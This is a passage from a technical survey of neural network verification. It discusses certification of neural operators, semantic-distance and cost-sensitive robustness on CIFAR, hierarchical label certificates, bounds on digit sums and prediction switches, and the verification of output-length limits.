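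A small residual also does not guarantee a small error in the solution. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) turns a bound on the residual into a bound on the error with stability estimates, which are theorems about how much error a residual can cause in a particular equation. For the Poisson equation on an interval of length $L$, with the solution fixed at both ends, the error is at most $L^2/8$ times the residual plus the error at the ends. This gave a proven error bound of 0.016 for a network whose actual error was 0.003. For the Helmholtz equation near a resonant frequency, a residual of at most 0.28 gave an error bound of 18, while the actual error was 0.0007. The bound on the residual was tight in both cases, and the looseness in the second came from the stability estimate, which has to hold for the worst possible residual of a given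 size.

### Networks that map functions to functions

Hsiang and colleagues studied neural operators, which take a whole function as input, such as the forces along a beam, and return another function. A computer stores these functions as values on a grid, and an ordinary verifier bounds the output only for changes to those values. In one of their examples, the input changes by up to 0.2 between eight grid points but not at the points themselves. The verifier therefore detects no change in the input or the output, although the true operator's output rises by 0.1 everywhere.

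Their method propagates functions as bounds and adds a rigorous limit on the error of each numerical integral. It requires a limit on how steeply the input function can change, because values at the grid points alone don't constrain the function between them. On four small networks, the proven output ranges were 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as those found by sampling. They also tested a network's predictions for a chaotic system over 25 steps. The largest residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000. The proven lower and upper bounds stayed close together throughout, so the jump came from the model, not the verifier.

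Hsiang and colleagues also applied the method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that its forecast for one afternoon in July 2023 did not exceed 47.24°C anywhere in a rectangle around California. The highest value on the model's grid was 47.19°C. This network is millions of times larger than the pendulum model, but this kind of proof is much easier because the weather data going into the model were fixed and only the location varied. When the input function itself varies, the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers. Hsiang and colleagues did not attempt a proof with varying input functions for the weather model, and they leave conservation laws to future work.

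Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, tested a law of this kind on much smaller networks. Their networks predict the concentration of a substance that drifts, spreads and decays, so its total mass should never rise. The specification has the same form as the pendulum's, with mass in place of energy and a tolerance of 0.05. Mass is a plain average of the concentrations, so $F$ is linear and needs no relaxation. The input set contained all sufficiently smooth concentration profiles within given limits, not just small balls around test data.

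An exact solver found violations in all ten networks, which had between 85 and 117 parameters, about as many as the pendulum model. Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tested whether a positive concentration could lead to a negative prediction. The solver proved this impossible for two networks, found counterexamples for five and ran out of time on three. Both proofs were for networks that had no ReLUs and were therefore linear. The violations are weak evidence about well-trained operators, because the training adjusted only the last layer, using 500 examples. The time limits are a more general problem, because a practical operator with 128 grid points and 32 values at each point would require matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, far larger than this approach can handle.

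## Mistakes across a label hierarchy

Ordinary robustness treats every change of label as equally bad, but some mistakes matter much more than others. Qin and colleagues point out that when a self-driving car's vision system passes labels to a controller, it may be acceptable to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. Many image datasets come with a label hierarchy that captures part of this difference. For example, CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, groups "hamster" and "mouse" under small mammals. Qin and colleagues used such a hierarchy to define a distance between labels, then set a limit on the average distance between a classifier's predictions and the true label.

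### Expected semantic distance

Write $d(i,j)$ for the distance from the true label $i$ to a label $j$, with $d(i,i)=0$. The classifier gives label $j$ the probability $P(j\mid x)$, which softmax computes from the logits $y$. The expected semantic distance is the average of $d(i,j)$ weighted by these probabilities, and the specification sets an upper limit $\epsilon$ on it:

$$\sum_j d(i,j)\,P(j\mid x) \le \epsilon, \qquad P(j\mid x) = \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

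The average is over the labels for a single image. The limit must hold for every image in the input set, which is again a norm ball around a test image.

Qin and colleagues tested the specification on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, four vehicles and six animals. They based the distances between labels on WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. Two words have a higher similarity score when fewer steps separate them in its hierarchy. The distance between two labels is $1/3$ minus their similarity score, where $1/3$ is the highest score for any two of the ten labels.

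| Pair of labels | Distance |
|---|---|
| Automobile and truck | 0.00 |
| Bird and frog | 0.08 |
| Cat and dog | 0.13 |
| Aeroplane and ship | 0.17 |
| Furthest pair within a group (vehicles or animals) | 0.22 |
| Closest vehicle and animal | 0.26 |
| Furthest vehicle and animal | 0.28 |

The specification uses $\epsilon = 0.23$, which is between the largest distance within a group and the smallest distance across groups. A mistake within a group therefore never violates the specification, however confident the classifier is. However, the distances measure steps in WordNet's hierarchy of words, not the harm a mistake does. A bird is closer to a frog than a cat is to a dog, because WordNet has extra levels for canines and felines.

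Softmax makes the specification nonlinear, but the fraction is easy to remove. Its denominator is positive and the same for every label, so both sides can be multiplied by it. Moving everything to the left gives

$$\sum_j \big(d(i,j) - \epsilon\big)\, e^{y_j} \le 0.$$

This is a sum of exponentials with fixed coefficients. Labels closer than the limit have negative coefficients, and labels further away have positive ones. For a photograph of a dog, the specification becomes

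$$0.03\,\big(e^{y_{\text{plane}}} + e^{y_{\text{car}}} + e^{y_{\text{ship}}} + e^{y_{\text{truck}}}\big) \le 0.23\,e^{y_{\text{dog}}} + 0.10\,e^{y_{\text{cat}}} + 0.06\,e^{y_{\text{bird}}} + 0.04\,e^{y_{\text{frog}}} + 0.02\,\big(e^{y_{\text{deer}}} + e^{y_{\text{horse}}}\big).$$

Multiplying by the denominator keeps the sign of the violation but changes its size. A positive result from the verifier therefore does not show how far the expected distance might exceed the limit. Finding the smallest limit that the verifier can prove requires repeating the calculation with different values of $\epsilon$.

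### Relaxing the exponential

Bound propagation gives limits $l \le y \le u$ for each logit. The exponential curve bends upwards, so between $l$ and $u$ it lies below the chord that joins its endpoints and above each of its tangents. With $\eta$ for the point where a tangent touches the curve,

$$e^{\eta}\,(y - \eta + 1) \;\le\; e^{y} \;\le\; \frac{e^{u}-e^{l}}{u-l}\,y + \frac{u\,e^{l} - l\,e^{u}}{u-l}.$$

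The verifier replaces each $e^{y_j}$ with a new variable that may take any value between these lines. In the worst case, the variables for distant labels are up at their chords and those for nearby labels are down at their tangents. With a finite number of tangents, all the constraints are linear, so a linear programme gives the bound.

The chord's largest error grows quickly as the interval widens, from 0.21 on $[0,1]$ to 1.5 on $[0,2]$ and 22 on $[0,4]$. For a square, the chord's largest error only quadruples each time the interval doubles in width.

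An example with two labels shows how the relaxation works. The true label has distance 0, the other label has distance 0.28, the limit is 0.23, and both logits lie in $[0,2]$. The specification is

$$F = -0.23\,e^{y_1} + 0.05\,e^{y_2} \le 0.$$

If the verifier treats the logits as independent, the worst case is $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = 2$. The bound is then $-0.23 + 0.05 \times 7.389 = 0.139$, which is positive and so does not prove the property.

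Now suppose that the network computes both logits from the same hidden value, so that they are always equal, and call their common value $t$. The tangent at zero gives $e^t \ge 1 + t$, and the chord gives $e^t \le 1 + 3.19\,t$. Using the tangent for the first label and the chord for the second,

$$F \le -0.23\,(1+t) + 0.05\,(1 + 3.19\,t) \approx -0.18 - 0.07\,t.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $t=0$, where it equals $-0.18$, so the specification is proved. This bound is exact, because the true value of $F$ is $-0.18\,e^t$.

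The failure in the independent case came entirely from ignoring the connection between the logits, not from the chord and the tangents, which touch the curve at both ends of the interval. The value 0.139 is the true maximum of $F$ over all pairs of logits in the square. A network that could output the logits 0 and 2 would give the distant label a probability of 88% and violate the specification.

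The same holds for any number of labels. Each exponential depends on one logit, so if the logits vary independently, the worst case puts every distant label at its upper limit and every nearby label at its lower limit. Finding it requires no solver. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves a closely related problem in transformers, the networks behind language models, which use softmax inside their layers. It finds the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score varies within its own interval. A tighter bound requires information that the intervals don't contain, such as correlations between the scores. The convex programme of Qin and colleagues keeps some of this information because its constraints connect the logits through the earlier layers.

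With only two labels, an ordinary robustness verifier could check the specification, because $F \le 0$ rearranges to $y_2 - y_1 \le \ln 4.6 \approx 1.53$, which is linear in the logits. With three or more labels, the specification generally can't be made linear this way.

Multiplying out the denominator also doesn't help when a later layer needs the probabilities themselves, as in a transformer. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive bounds on each probability for such cases in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. Earlier methods wrote the first probability as $1/q$, where $q = 1 + \sum_{j\ne1} e^{y_j - y_1}$, and bounded both the exponentials and the reciprocal above and below by straight lines. Wei and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability, $-\ln q$. It is a concave function of the logits, so it can serve as its own upper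 bound, and only the step from the logarithm back to the probability needs a chord. They prove that their upper bound is at least as tight as the best one from the reciprocal, and in their numerical tests its error was about half as large. Four years after the experiments on semantic distance, they described formal reasoning about softmax outputs as "under-explored".

### Results on CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues used a network with four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 860,000 parameters, about 7,000 times as many as their pendulum model had. Each proof took 3 to 10 seconds on a desktop computer. At every radius up to 6/255, the verification bound was within 0.9 percentage points of the adversarial bound, so the relaxation was nearly tight on this network. It was much looser when the specification involved products of probabilities from several images.

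The network may contribute as much as the relaxation to the small gap, because Qin and colleagues used certified training. They did not report the gap for a network with ordinary training.

Like the pendulum experiment, this one compared two models with the same architecture. Model A's training penalised failures of robustness more heavily.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness proved | 24.61% at radius 8/255 | 39.25% at radius 2/255 |
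| Semantic specification proved | 93.5% | 84.3% |

The paper does not give the radius for the second row, and the radii in the first row differ, so the table does not show which model has better standard robustness at any one radius. It does suggest that the semantic specification is much easier to satisfy, partly because that specification permits mistakes within a group. The specification also permits considerable uncertainty about the group itself, as a calculation from the distance table shows.

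Qin and colleagues illustrated the difference between the models on a two-dimensional plane in input space that passes through photographs of an aeroplane, a ship and a truck. They coloured each point by the label each model predicted. Model A predicted vehicles more consistently across this plane. But most of the plane is far from any test image, where the proofs do not apply, and one plane is weak evidence about a whole model.

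### An uninformative classifier passes

Consider a classifier that ignores the image and gives every label a probability of 0.1. Its expected semantic distance is a tenth of the sum of the distances from the true label. For an aeroplane this is

$$\frac{0.17 + 2(0.22) + 0.26 + 2(0.27) + 3(0.28)}{10} = 0.225.$$

| True label | Expected distance |
|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.225 |
| Ship | 0.222 |
| Deer, horse | 0.216 |
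| Cat | 0.207 |
| Automobile, truck | 0.206 |
| Frog | 0.200 |
| Dog | 0.195 |
| Bird | 0.191 |

All ten values are below the limit of 0.23, and the classifier's output never changes, so it satisfies the specification for every image at every radius. Its verification bound is 100%, higher than model A's, although its accuracy is only 10%.

A lower limit would not solve the problem. The limit must be at least 0.22 to permit confident mistakes within a group, and the uninformative classifier stays below 0.22 for at least eight of the ten classes.

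The specification excludes confident errors between distant classes, but how confident they must be depends on the rest of the prediction. For example, "dog" is 0.26 from every vehicle class. If a classifier sees a photograph of a dog and gives all its non-vehicle probability to "dog", the vehicle classes need more than 88% in total to violate the limit. If that probability goes to "deer" or "horse" instead, which are 0.21 from "dog", the vehicle classes need only 40%. A classifier could therefore give "aeroplane" 85% and "dog" 15% and still satisfy the specification. A controller that acts on the most likely label would then treat the dog as an aeroplane, which is the kind of mistake the specification was supposed to prevent.

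This weakens the comparison between models A and B. Penalizing robustness failures more heavily can make a classifier less confident, which makes it easier to pass. Model A's higher score could come from distinguishing the two groups better, from flatter probabilities, or from both. Qin and colleagues say the models had similar accuracy but do not give the figures. Each model's average confidence, and the share of images whose most likely label is in the right group, would help to separate these explanations.

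Setting the distances to 0 within a group and 1 across groups would fix the main problem, because the expected distance would then equal the total probability assigned to the wrong group. For the uninformative classifier, this is 0.4 when the image shows an animal and 0.6 when it shows a vehicle, so a limit of 0.3 would reject it in both cases. The relaxation works the same way with these distances. Another option is to add an upper limit on the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

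### Costs instead of distances

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix instead of probabilities. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the cost of mistaking class $i$ for class $j$. An image of class $i$ passes if no label $j$ with a positive cost can score higher than $i$ anywhere in the norm ball. This condition is a set of ordinary linear specifications, one for each costly mistake. Unlike a distance, the matrix can be asymmetric, which suits many applications better. For example, treating a malicious program as harmless is usually worse than the reverse.

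The figures below compare a network trained to resist all changes of label with networks trained to resist only the serious ones. Each figure is the share of relevant CIFAR-10 test images for which the verifier found no proof at a radius of 2/255.

| Costly mistakes | Trained against all changes | Trained against costly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Cat to aeroplane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
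| Dog to any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| Any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| Any vehicle to any animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

Classification error on unaltered images also fell, from 31.80% to between 26.65% and 30.69%, so the networks became more robust without losing accuracy. For the network without special training (first column), the verifier could rule out confusion with vehicles for 83% of the animals, but could rule out every change of label for only 43% of the dogs. Mistakes across groups seem much easier to rule out than mistakes in general.

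This specification also has trivial solutions. A classifier that scores every animal label above every vehicle label, whatever the image shows, will never mistake an animal for a vehicle. Zhang and Evans guard against this by selecting only trained networks with an overall classification error below 35% on a separate set of images. The semantic distance experiments would have benefited from a similar published figure.

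Penalties can also be graded by how serious a mistake is. In one test, mistaking a vehicle for an animal carried ten times the penalty of mistaking it for another vehicle. Training with these penalties reduced the average penalty per image from 4.183 to 3.095, counting only mistakes that the verifier could not rule out. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that the penalties in their experiments were artificial and that their method was limited to small networks and simple input sets.

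### Larger networks and probabilistic guarantees

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend cost-sensitive guarantees to larger networks. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network predicts most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label under the noise and $p_B$ the probability of its strongest rival. The prediction of the smoothed classifier cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

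$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To make the guarantee cost-sensitive, Xin and colleagues let $p_B$ be the probability of the strongest *costly* rival. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$, the top label has a probability of 60%, a harmless rival has 35% and a costly one has 5%. The standard radius is 0.16, while the cost-sensitive radius is 0.47.

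The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size matters much less than it does for a convex relaxation. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the probabilities are estimated from a finite sample.

On CIFAR-10, with cat as the protected class and only one mistake treated as costly, the method certified 93.5% of the relevant images and had an overall accuracy of 80.9%. The convex relaxation of Zhang and Evans certified almost as many, 92.4%, but its accuracy was only 61.2%. Xin and colleagues report that the relaxation was not feasible on their larger datasets.

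One of those datasets contains photographs of skin lesions, and missing a malignant lesion was weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The classifier's predictions were certified for 34.4% of malignant lesions, compared with 21.1% for the best method that weighted all errors equally. Even without an attack, the classifier recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions. Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, mostly because benign lesions are so common in the data.

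### Certifying a coarser label

If a classifier does not clearly separate two similar labels, one can still try to certify that its prediction stays within the group that contains both. Such a guarantee would exclude what *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls hierarchical adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that move the prediction into a different coarse class.

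Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, certify groups of labels without random sampling. Their classifier meets the requirement at an image if, for some number $k$, the same $k$ labels have the highest scores (logits), in any order, throughout the norm ball, and all belong to one permitted group. They prove this by bounding how fast the difference between any two scores can change as the image changes. If the lowest score inside the set exceeds every score outside it by more than that difference can change within the ball, no outside label can enter the set. They approximate these rates with an iterative calculation, so the guarantee depends on the calculation having converged.

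On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, letting the network certify a group when it could not certify a single label raised certified accuracy from 28.1% to 32.3% at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. The network still rejected 60% of the images because it could certify neither. In another experiment, Leino and Fredrikson permitted any set of up to five labels, regardless of group. For 78% of the images this network could certify, the labels still all fell within one group.

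The best groups of labels do not always follow a taxonomy. In EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, each image has one label even if it shows a road through farmland. A standard certified network rejected 39% of the highway images. When Leino and Fredrikson allowed sets of up to three labels, a new network could certify 72% of those rejected images, often with a set containing "highway" and a label for the surrounding land. Rivers and highways also look alike at the resolution of these images. Allowing these two labels to be grouped with any other raised certified accuracy across the dataset from 74.9% to 79.8%.

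*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) applies the idea to image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. The standard smoothing method certifies a pixel's label only if the network predicts it in more than a fixed share of the noisy trials, and otherwise abstains. If the predictions for a pixel keep switching between "car" and "truck", neither may be frequent enough, although the pixel is clearly part of a vehicle. The adaptive method first runs a few trials to compare how often the two most common labels occur. The closer their frequencies, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then tests that label on new trials, because reusing the trials that influenced the choice of label would bias the test.

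A method that can choose coarse labels could certify everything by labelling each pixel "everything". Anani and colleagues prevent this with a score that they call certified information gain. Suppose there are $n$ fine labels in total. A pixel with a correct certified label that covers $g$ of them earns

$$1 - \frac{\ln g}{\ln n}.$$

Predicting a fine label scores 1, and predicting "everything" scores 0. With 19 fine labels, predicting a coarse label that covers six of them scores 0.39. A similar score would have shown that the CIFAR-10 classifier was uninformative, because a prediction that rules nothing out scores 0.

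The benefits were small by this measure. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset with 171 classes, the share of pixels on which the method abstained fell from 21.7% to 14.2%, but the average information gain rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, abstentions fell from 7.3% to 5.2% and the gain rose from 0.89 to 0.90. Most of the newly labeled pixels received coarse labels, which carry less information. Coarse labels may still be useful to a driving system that mainly needs to know whether an area is drivable.

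More recent work accounts for the importance of classes in other parts of the problem. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) bounds the number of pixels of a chosen class that an attacker can make the network miss, and therefore the false-negative rate for that class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses WordNet distances to define the input set instead of the output relation. It measures a change to an image by how far it moves the image towards images with other labels, weighting those labels by their distance from the true label.

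### Building the hierarchy into the network

Some relations between labels need no verifier because the architecture can enforce them, much as a Hamiltonian network enforces the conservation of its learned energy. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, do this for tasks in which an input can have several labels at once. Their network computes a separate score $h_A$ between 0 and 1 for each class $A$, and assigns every label whose score reaches a threshold. Without further constraints, it might label a medical image "stomach" but not "gastrointestinal system". They therefore add a final layer that replaces the score of each class with the highest score among the class and all its subclasses:

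$$s_A = \max_{B \in D_A} h_B,$$

where $D_A$ contains $A$ and its subclasses. If $B$ is a subclass of $A$, then everything in $D_B$ is also in $D_A$, so $s_A$ cannot be smaller than $s_B$. The network can never assign a label without also assigning every broader label above it. This holds for all inputs, all weights and all thresholds, and the proof does not depend on the size of the network.

The extra layer creates a problem in training. Suppose an input belongs to a broad class but not to its only subclass, and the network gives the broad class a score of 0.1 and the subclass 0.3. The layer then raises the broad class's score to 0.3. Ordinary training increases this output further by increasing the subclass's score, even though the input doesn't belong to the subclass. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a subclass's score counts towards a correct broad label only if the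 input belongs to that subclass. Training then lowers the subclass's score and raises the broad class's own score. The resulting network performed best on 17 of 20 datasets, most of them about gene functions.

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the approach to more complex logical relations between classes. *GHiML* (2026) applies the original design to photographs of the seabed and calls it the "predominant framework" for classification under a hierarchy.

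The extra layer is useful when each class has its own independent score. An ordinary softmax classifier does not need it, because the probability of "animal" is the sum of the probabilities of all the animal classes and so is never smaller than the probability of "dog". In either case, the guarantee is only that the labels are consistent with each other, so a network that labels a photograph of a truck both "dog" and "animal" satisfies it.

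## Sums, switches and output lengths

Each specification so far concerns one prediction, but many systems combine several. For example, an accounting program adds up the digits it reads, a forecaster revises a prediction every day, and a captioning model chooses each word based on the previous ones. A specification for such a system can limit the combined result while allowing individual mistakes that don't harm it. The verifier must then track how the predictions interact, and it loses much of its precision in doing so.

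### Errors in a sum of digits

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues took two images of handwritten digits and bounded how far an attacker could push the sum of the predicted digits from the true sum. The attacker splits a total budget $\epsilon$ between the images, changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon_a$ in one and $\epsilon_b$ in the other, with $\epsilon_a + \epsilon_b \le \epsilon$.

The paper doesn't give the details of the encoding. An example shows why the shared budget matters. Suppose the images show a 4 and a 1. A verifier has proved that the 4 cannot turn into a 9 within a radius of 3/255 and the 1 cannot turn into a 7 within 4/255, and has ruled out every other mistake. With a budget of 6/255, either mistake may be possible, but both together would need more than 7/255. The sum can therefore be at most $4+7=11$, an error of 6. A verifier that gave each image the full budget would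 have to allow $9+7=16$, an error of 11.

Dvijotham and colleagues ran the test on a network with two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons. They describe their bounds as tight, meaning close to the largest errors that a search found, but their plot covers only one randomly chosen pair of images.

The 2019 version, by Qin and colleagues, limits an average instead of a worst case. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with true sum $s$, the specification is

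$$\sum_{j,k} |j+k-s|\;P(j\mid x_1)\,P(k\mid x_2) \;\le\; 1,$$

where $P$ is the classifier's softmax probability. The left-hand side is the expected error of the sum if one draws each digit at random from the classifier's probabilities. It must stay within the limit for all changes of up to $\delta$ in each pixel of both images. There is no shared budget.

To meet this specification, a classifier must be confident as well as correct. Suppose it gives "5" a probability of 80% on each of two images of a 5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Both predicted digits are right, so the 2018 test would record no error, but the expected error is 1.03, which violates the limit. A classifier that gives every digit 10% has an expected error of at least 3.3 for every pair, so the trivial solution that passed the semantic distance test fails here. The need for confidence may also explain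 why the network did poorly even on unaltered images. It had 15,880 parameters and provably kept its label on 68.16% of single images at a radius of 25/255, yet only 72.6% of unaltered pairs met the limit.

### The cost of multiplying probabilities

The absolute value is what forces the multiplication. The expected *signed* error of a sum is just the sum of the expected signed errors, one per image. But a digit that is too high can cancel one that is too low, and whether it does depends on both labels at once, so the specification needs the probability of every pair of labels. Clearing the denominators, as for semantic distance, gives

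$$\sum_{j,k} \big(|j+k-s| - 1\big)\, e^{y_j}\, e^{y'_k} \;\le\; 0,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the logits for the two images. Two digits give 100 products, and four give 10,000.

In the semantic distance specification, each exponential appeared once with a fixed coefficient, so the worst case could be found by moving it in one direction. Here each exponential appears in many products with different signs. If the true digits are 3 and 5, the term for reading the 3 as a 4 has coefficient $-1$ when the second label is 4 and $+1$ when it is 6. A relaxation that encloses each product separately can let $e^{y_4}$ be large in one product and small in the other. For example, if $p$, $q$ and $r$ lie in $[0,1]$ and $q$ always equals $r$, then $pq - pr$ is always zero, but at $p=q=r=1/2$ the McCormick inequalities allow the first product to be $1/2$ and the second to be 0.

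A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so a verifier could apply the chord from the previous section to $y_j + y'_k$. But that sum has a wider range than either logit, which makes the chord less accurate. If each logit has a range of width 2, the chord overstates the exponential by up to 21% of its largest value for one digit, 41% for two, 54% for three and 62% for four.

Qin and colleagues measured how the gap between the adversarial bound and the verification bound grows with the number of digits $N$.

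| Digits added | Gap at radius 2/255 | Gap at radius 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 19.9 points |
| 3 | 14.1 points | 49.7 points |
| 4 | 26.1 points | 51.8 points |

The gap barely grows in the last step of the right-hand column because it had little room left to grow. With four digits, only 53.3% of the unaltered sets met the specification, and the adversarial bound should not exceed that share. Since the gap is 51.8 points, the verifier proved the specification for at most about 1.5% of the sets.

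These figures come from the paper's appendix. For two digits, the main text reports smaller gaps of less than 1.5 points at radii up to 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. The paper names the same network in both places and does not explain the difference. A different selection of images, a different limit on the error or a weaker search could each have caused it. The trend with $N$ is more reliable than the individual figures because it comes from a single set of experiments.

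Qin and colleagues suspected that the products were the cause and suggested relaxations designed for signomials, a class of functions that includes weighted sums of exponentials like the one above. The verifier can also avoid the products by proving limits on each digit's expected error that add up to 1. This is enough because the error of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate errors. Each limit is a semantic distance specification with $|j-i|$ as the distance, and the verifier can check the images one at a time. However, this method ignores errors that cancel, so it can overestimate the expected error of the sum. If one digit is 3 too high with a probability of 10% and the other is 3 too low with the same probability, the true expected error is 0.54, but the separate errors add up to 0.60. The difference is small when mistakes are rare.

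In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the arithmetic separately, using a similar task. Their system passes a digit classifier's probabilities through a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of each possible sum. The specification is ordinary robustness, so small input changes must not alter the most probable sum. They bounded the classifier with interval arithmetic, then handled the circuit with either more interval arithmetic or an exact solver. The figures are for a radius of 0.001.

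| Digits added | Proved, circuit relaxed | Proved, circuit solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Relaxing the products lowered the results by at most 1.6 points. Nearly all of the decline down the right-hand column would be expected if each digit had a 95.2% chance of passing and all of them had to pass.

This does not contradict the large gaps that Qin and colleagues found. If both groups scaled pixels from 0 to 1, the radius here is about an eighth of 2/255. At such a small radius the probabilities have narrow ranges, so the value of any one probability can differ only slightly between products. The exact solver also received only a separate interval for each probability, so the comparison leaves out any precision the verifier had already lost inside the classifier. At a radius of 0.01, where the products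 might matter more, the exact solver did not finish any five-digit example in 72 hours.

### Counting switches in a prediction

Dvijotham and colleagues also studied predictions that a classifier makes repeatedly as new data arrives. They used the commit histories (records of saved changes) of 10,000 software projects on GitHub. The classifier predicts whether a project will reach more than 40 commits within 250 days. Its inputs include the time left and the progress towards 40, both scaled to between 0 and 1. A useful forecast should not keep changing, so the specification limits how many times the prediction can switch between "yes" and "no" when an attacker may alter the features by up to 3% at every time step.

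The number of switches is not a linear function of any network's output. The method therefore has two stages. The verifier first takes each time step alone and uses the dual method to find which labels it cannot rule out. With two labels, this means checking ordinary robustness once per step. Dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a long problem from answers to shorter ones, then finds the sequence of remaining labels with the most switches. Let $R_t$ be the set of labels that the verifier could not rule out at step $t$, and let $m_t(a)$ be the largest number of switches in any sequence that ends with label $a$ at step $t$. Then $m_1(a) = 0$, and

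$$m_t(a) = \max_{b \in R_{t-1}} \big( m_{t-1}(b) + [a \ne b] \big) \quad \text{for } a \in R_t,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a project starts well and then becomes inactive. A 3% change might produce either label in the first two steps, but after that the verifier can rule out "yes".

| Step | Labels not ruled out | Most switches ending in "yes" | Most switches ending in "no" |
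|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, no | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | no | – | 2 |
| 4 | no | – | 2 |

The best sequence ending in "no" at step 3 extends one that ends in "yes" at step 2 and already has one switch, so it has two. The bound is 2, from the sequence no, yes, no, no. Listing all four sequences would also work here, but with 250 steps and two labels there could be $2^{250}$ sequences, while the recursion needs about 1,000 comparisons.

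The bound is sound because every attack produces, at each step, a label that the verifier did not rule out, so the recursion covers the resulting sequence. The bound can be pessimistic for two reasons. The relaxation may fail to rule out a label that no attack can produce, and the recursion may join labels that no single attack can produce together. Suppose the attacker in the example can only inflate the commit count by 3% at every step or deflate it by 3% at every step. Inflating gives "yes, yes, no, no", which has one switch, and deflating gives "no" every time. The sequence with two switches would require deflating at the first step and inflating at the second. If the attacker can choose a new change at each step and each prediction uses only that step's features, only the relaxation can make the bound pessimistic.

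Dvijotham and colleagues averaged the bound over 100 projects that the classifier had not seen. The predictions were easy to change in the projects' early days, when there was little information. They report the results only in a plot, which compares the bound with the number of switches the best attack achieved. A low bound has to be read alongside the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that always answers "no" never switches.

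### Limits on output length

A model that writes text produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end marker. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step. An input that prevents the end marker from appearing can waste computing time or break a program that expects a short answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), another DeepMind project, defines a specification that the model must stop within $K$ tokens for every input in a stated set. It assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

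Length is a whole number, so it gives a search no slope to follow. Their search instead tries to keep the end marker's logit below that of the best other token at every step. The verifier uses the same quantity. Write $o_t[z]$ for the logit of token $z$ at step $t$, and consider

$$\max_{x \in S}\; \min_{t=1,\dots,K} \Big( \max_{z \ne \text{end}} o_t[z] - o_t[\text{end}] \Big).$$

A positive value means that some input in the set makes the model continue through all $K$ steps. If the value is negative, then for every input in the set, the model outputs the end marker at one of those steps.

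Wang and colleagues compute this maximum with mixed-integer programming, an exact search over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and so does each possible token at each step. Call the token variables $\delta_y$. They must add up to 1, and for every token $y$,

$$o_{\max} \ge o_y, \qquad o_{\max} \le o_y + (u - l_y)(1 - \delta_y),$$

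where $l_y$ is a lower limit on the logit $o_y$ and $u$ is the largest of the upper limits on the logits. If $\delta_y = 1$, the two constraints force $o_y$ to equal the maximum. If $\delta_y = 0$, the second has enough slack to have no effect. The input for the next step is the sum of all the token vectors, each multiplied by its $\delta_y$, which picks out the vector of the chosen token. The whole-number requirement matters here. A convex relaxation would allow $\delta_y$ to be a fraction, and the next step could then receive a blend of several tokens that the model never sees in practice.

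The paper covers three models but contains proofs for only the smallest, which reads a wide image of one to three handwritten digits and lists them. It has a four-layer image network and a recurrent network with 32 hidden values, and its accuracy is 91.2%. The specification was that the list should not become longer than the correct one. On 100 images, with pixel values from $-1$ to 1, the search found no violation at radii up to 0.01. At a radius of 0.25, it found a change that made the model read a single 3 as 3, 3, 5, 3. Limited to 30 minutes per image, the solver proved the specification at small radii, but it ran out of time on a large share of the images as the radius grew.

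The other two models were only attacked:

- **Show-and-Tell**, a captioning model for ordinary photographs, rarely wrote long captions. Among 500 images, with changes of up to 0.5 in each pixel, the search found one that led to a caption longer than the 20-word limit in the training data. It had 25 words.
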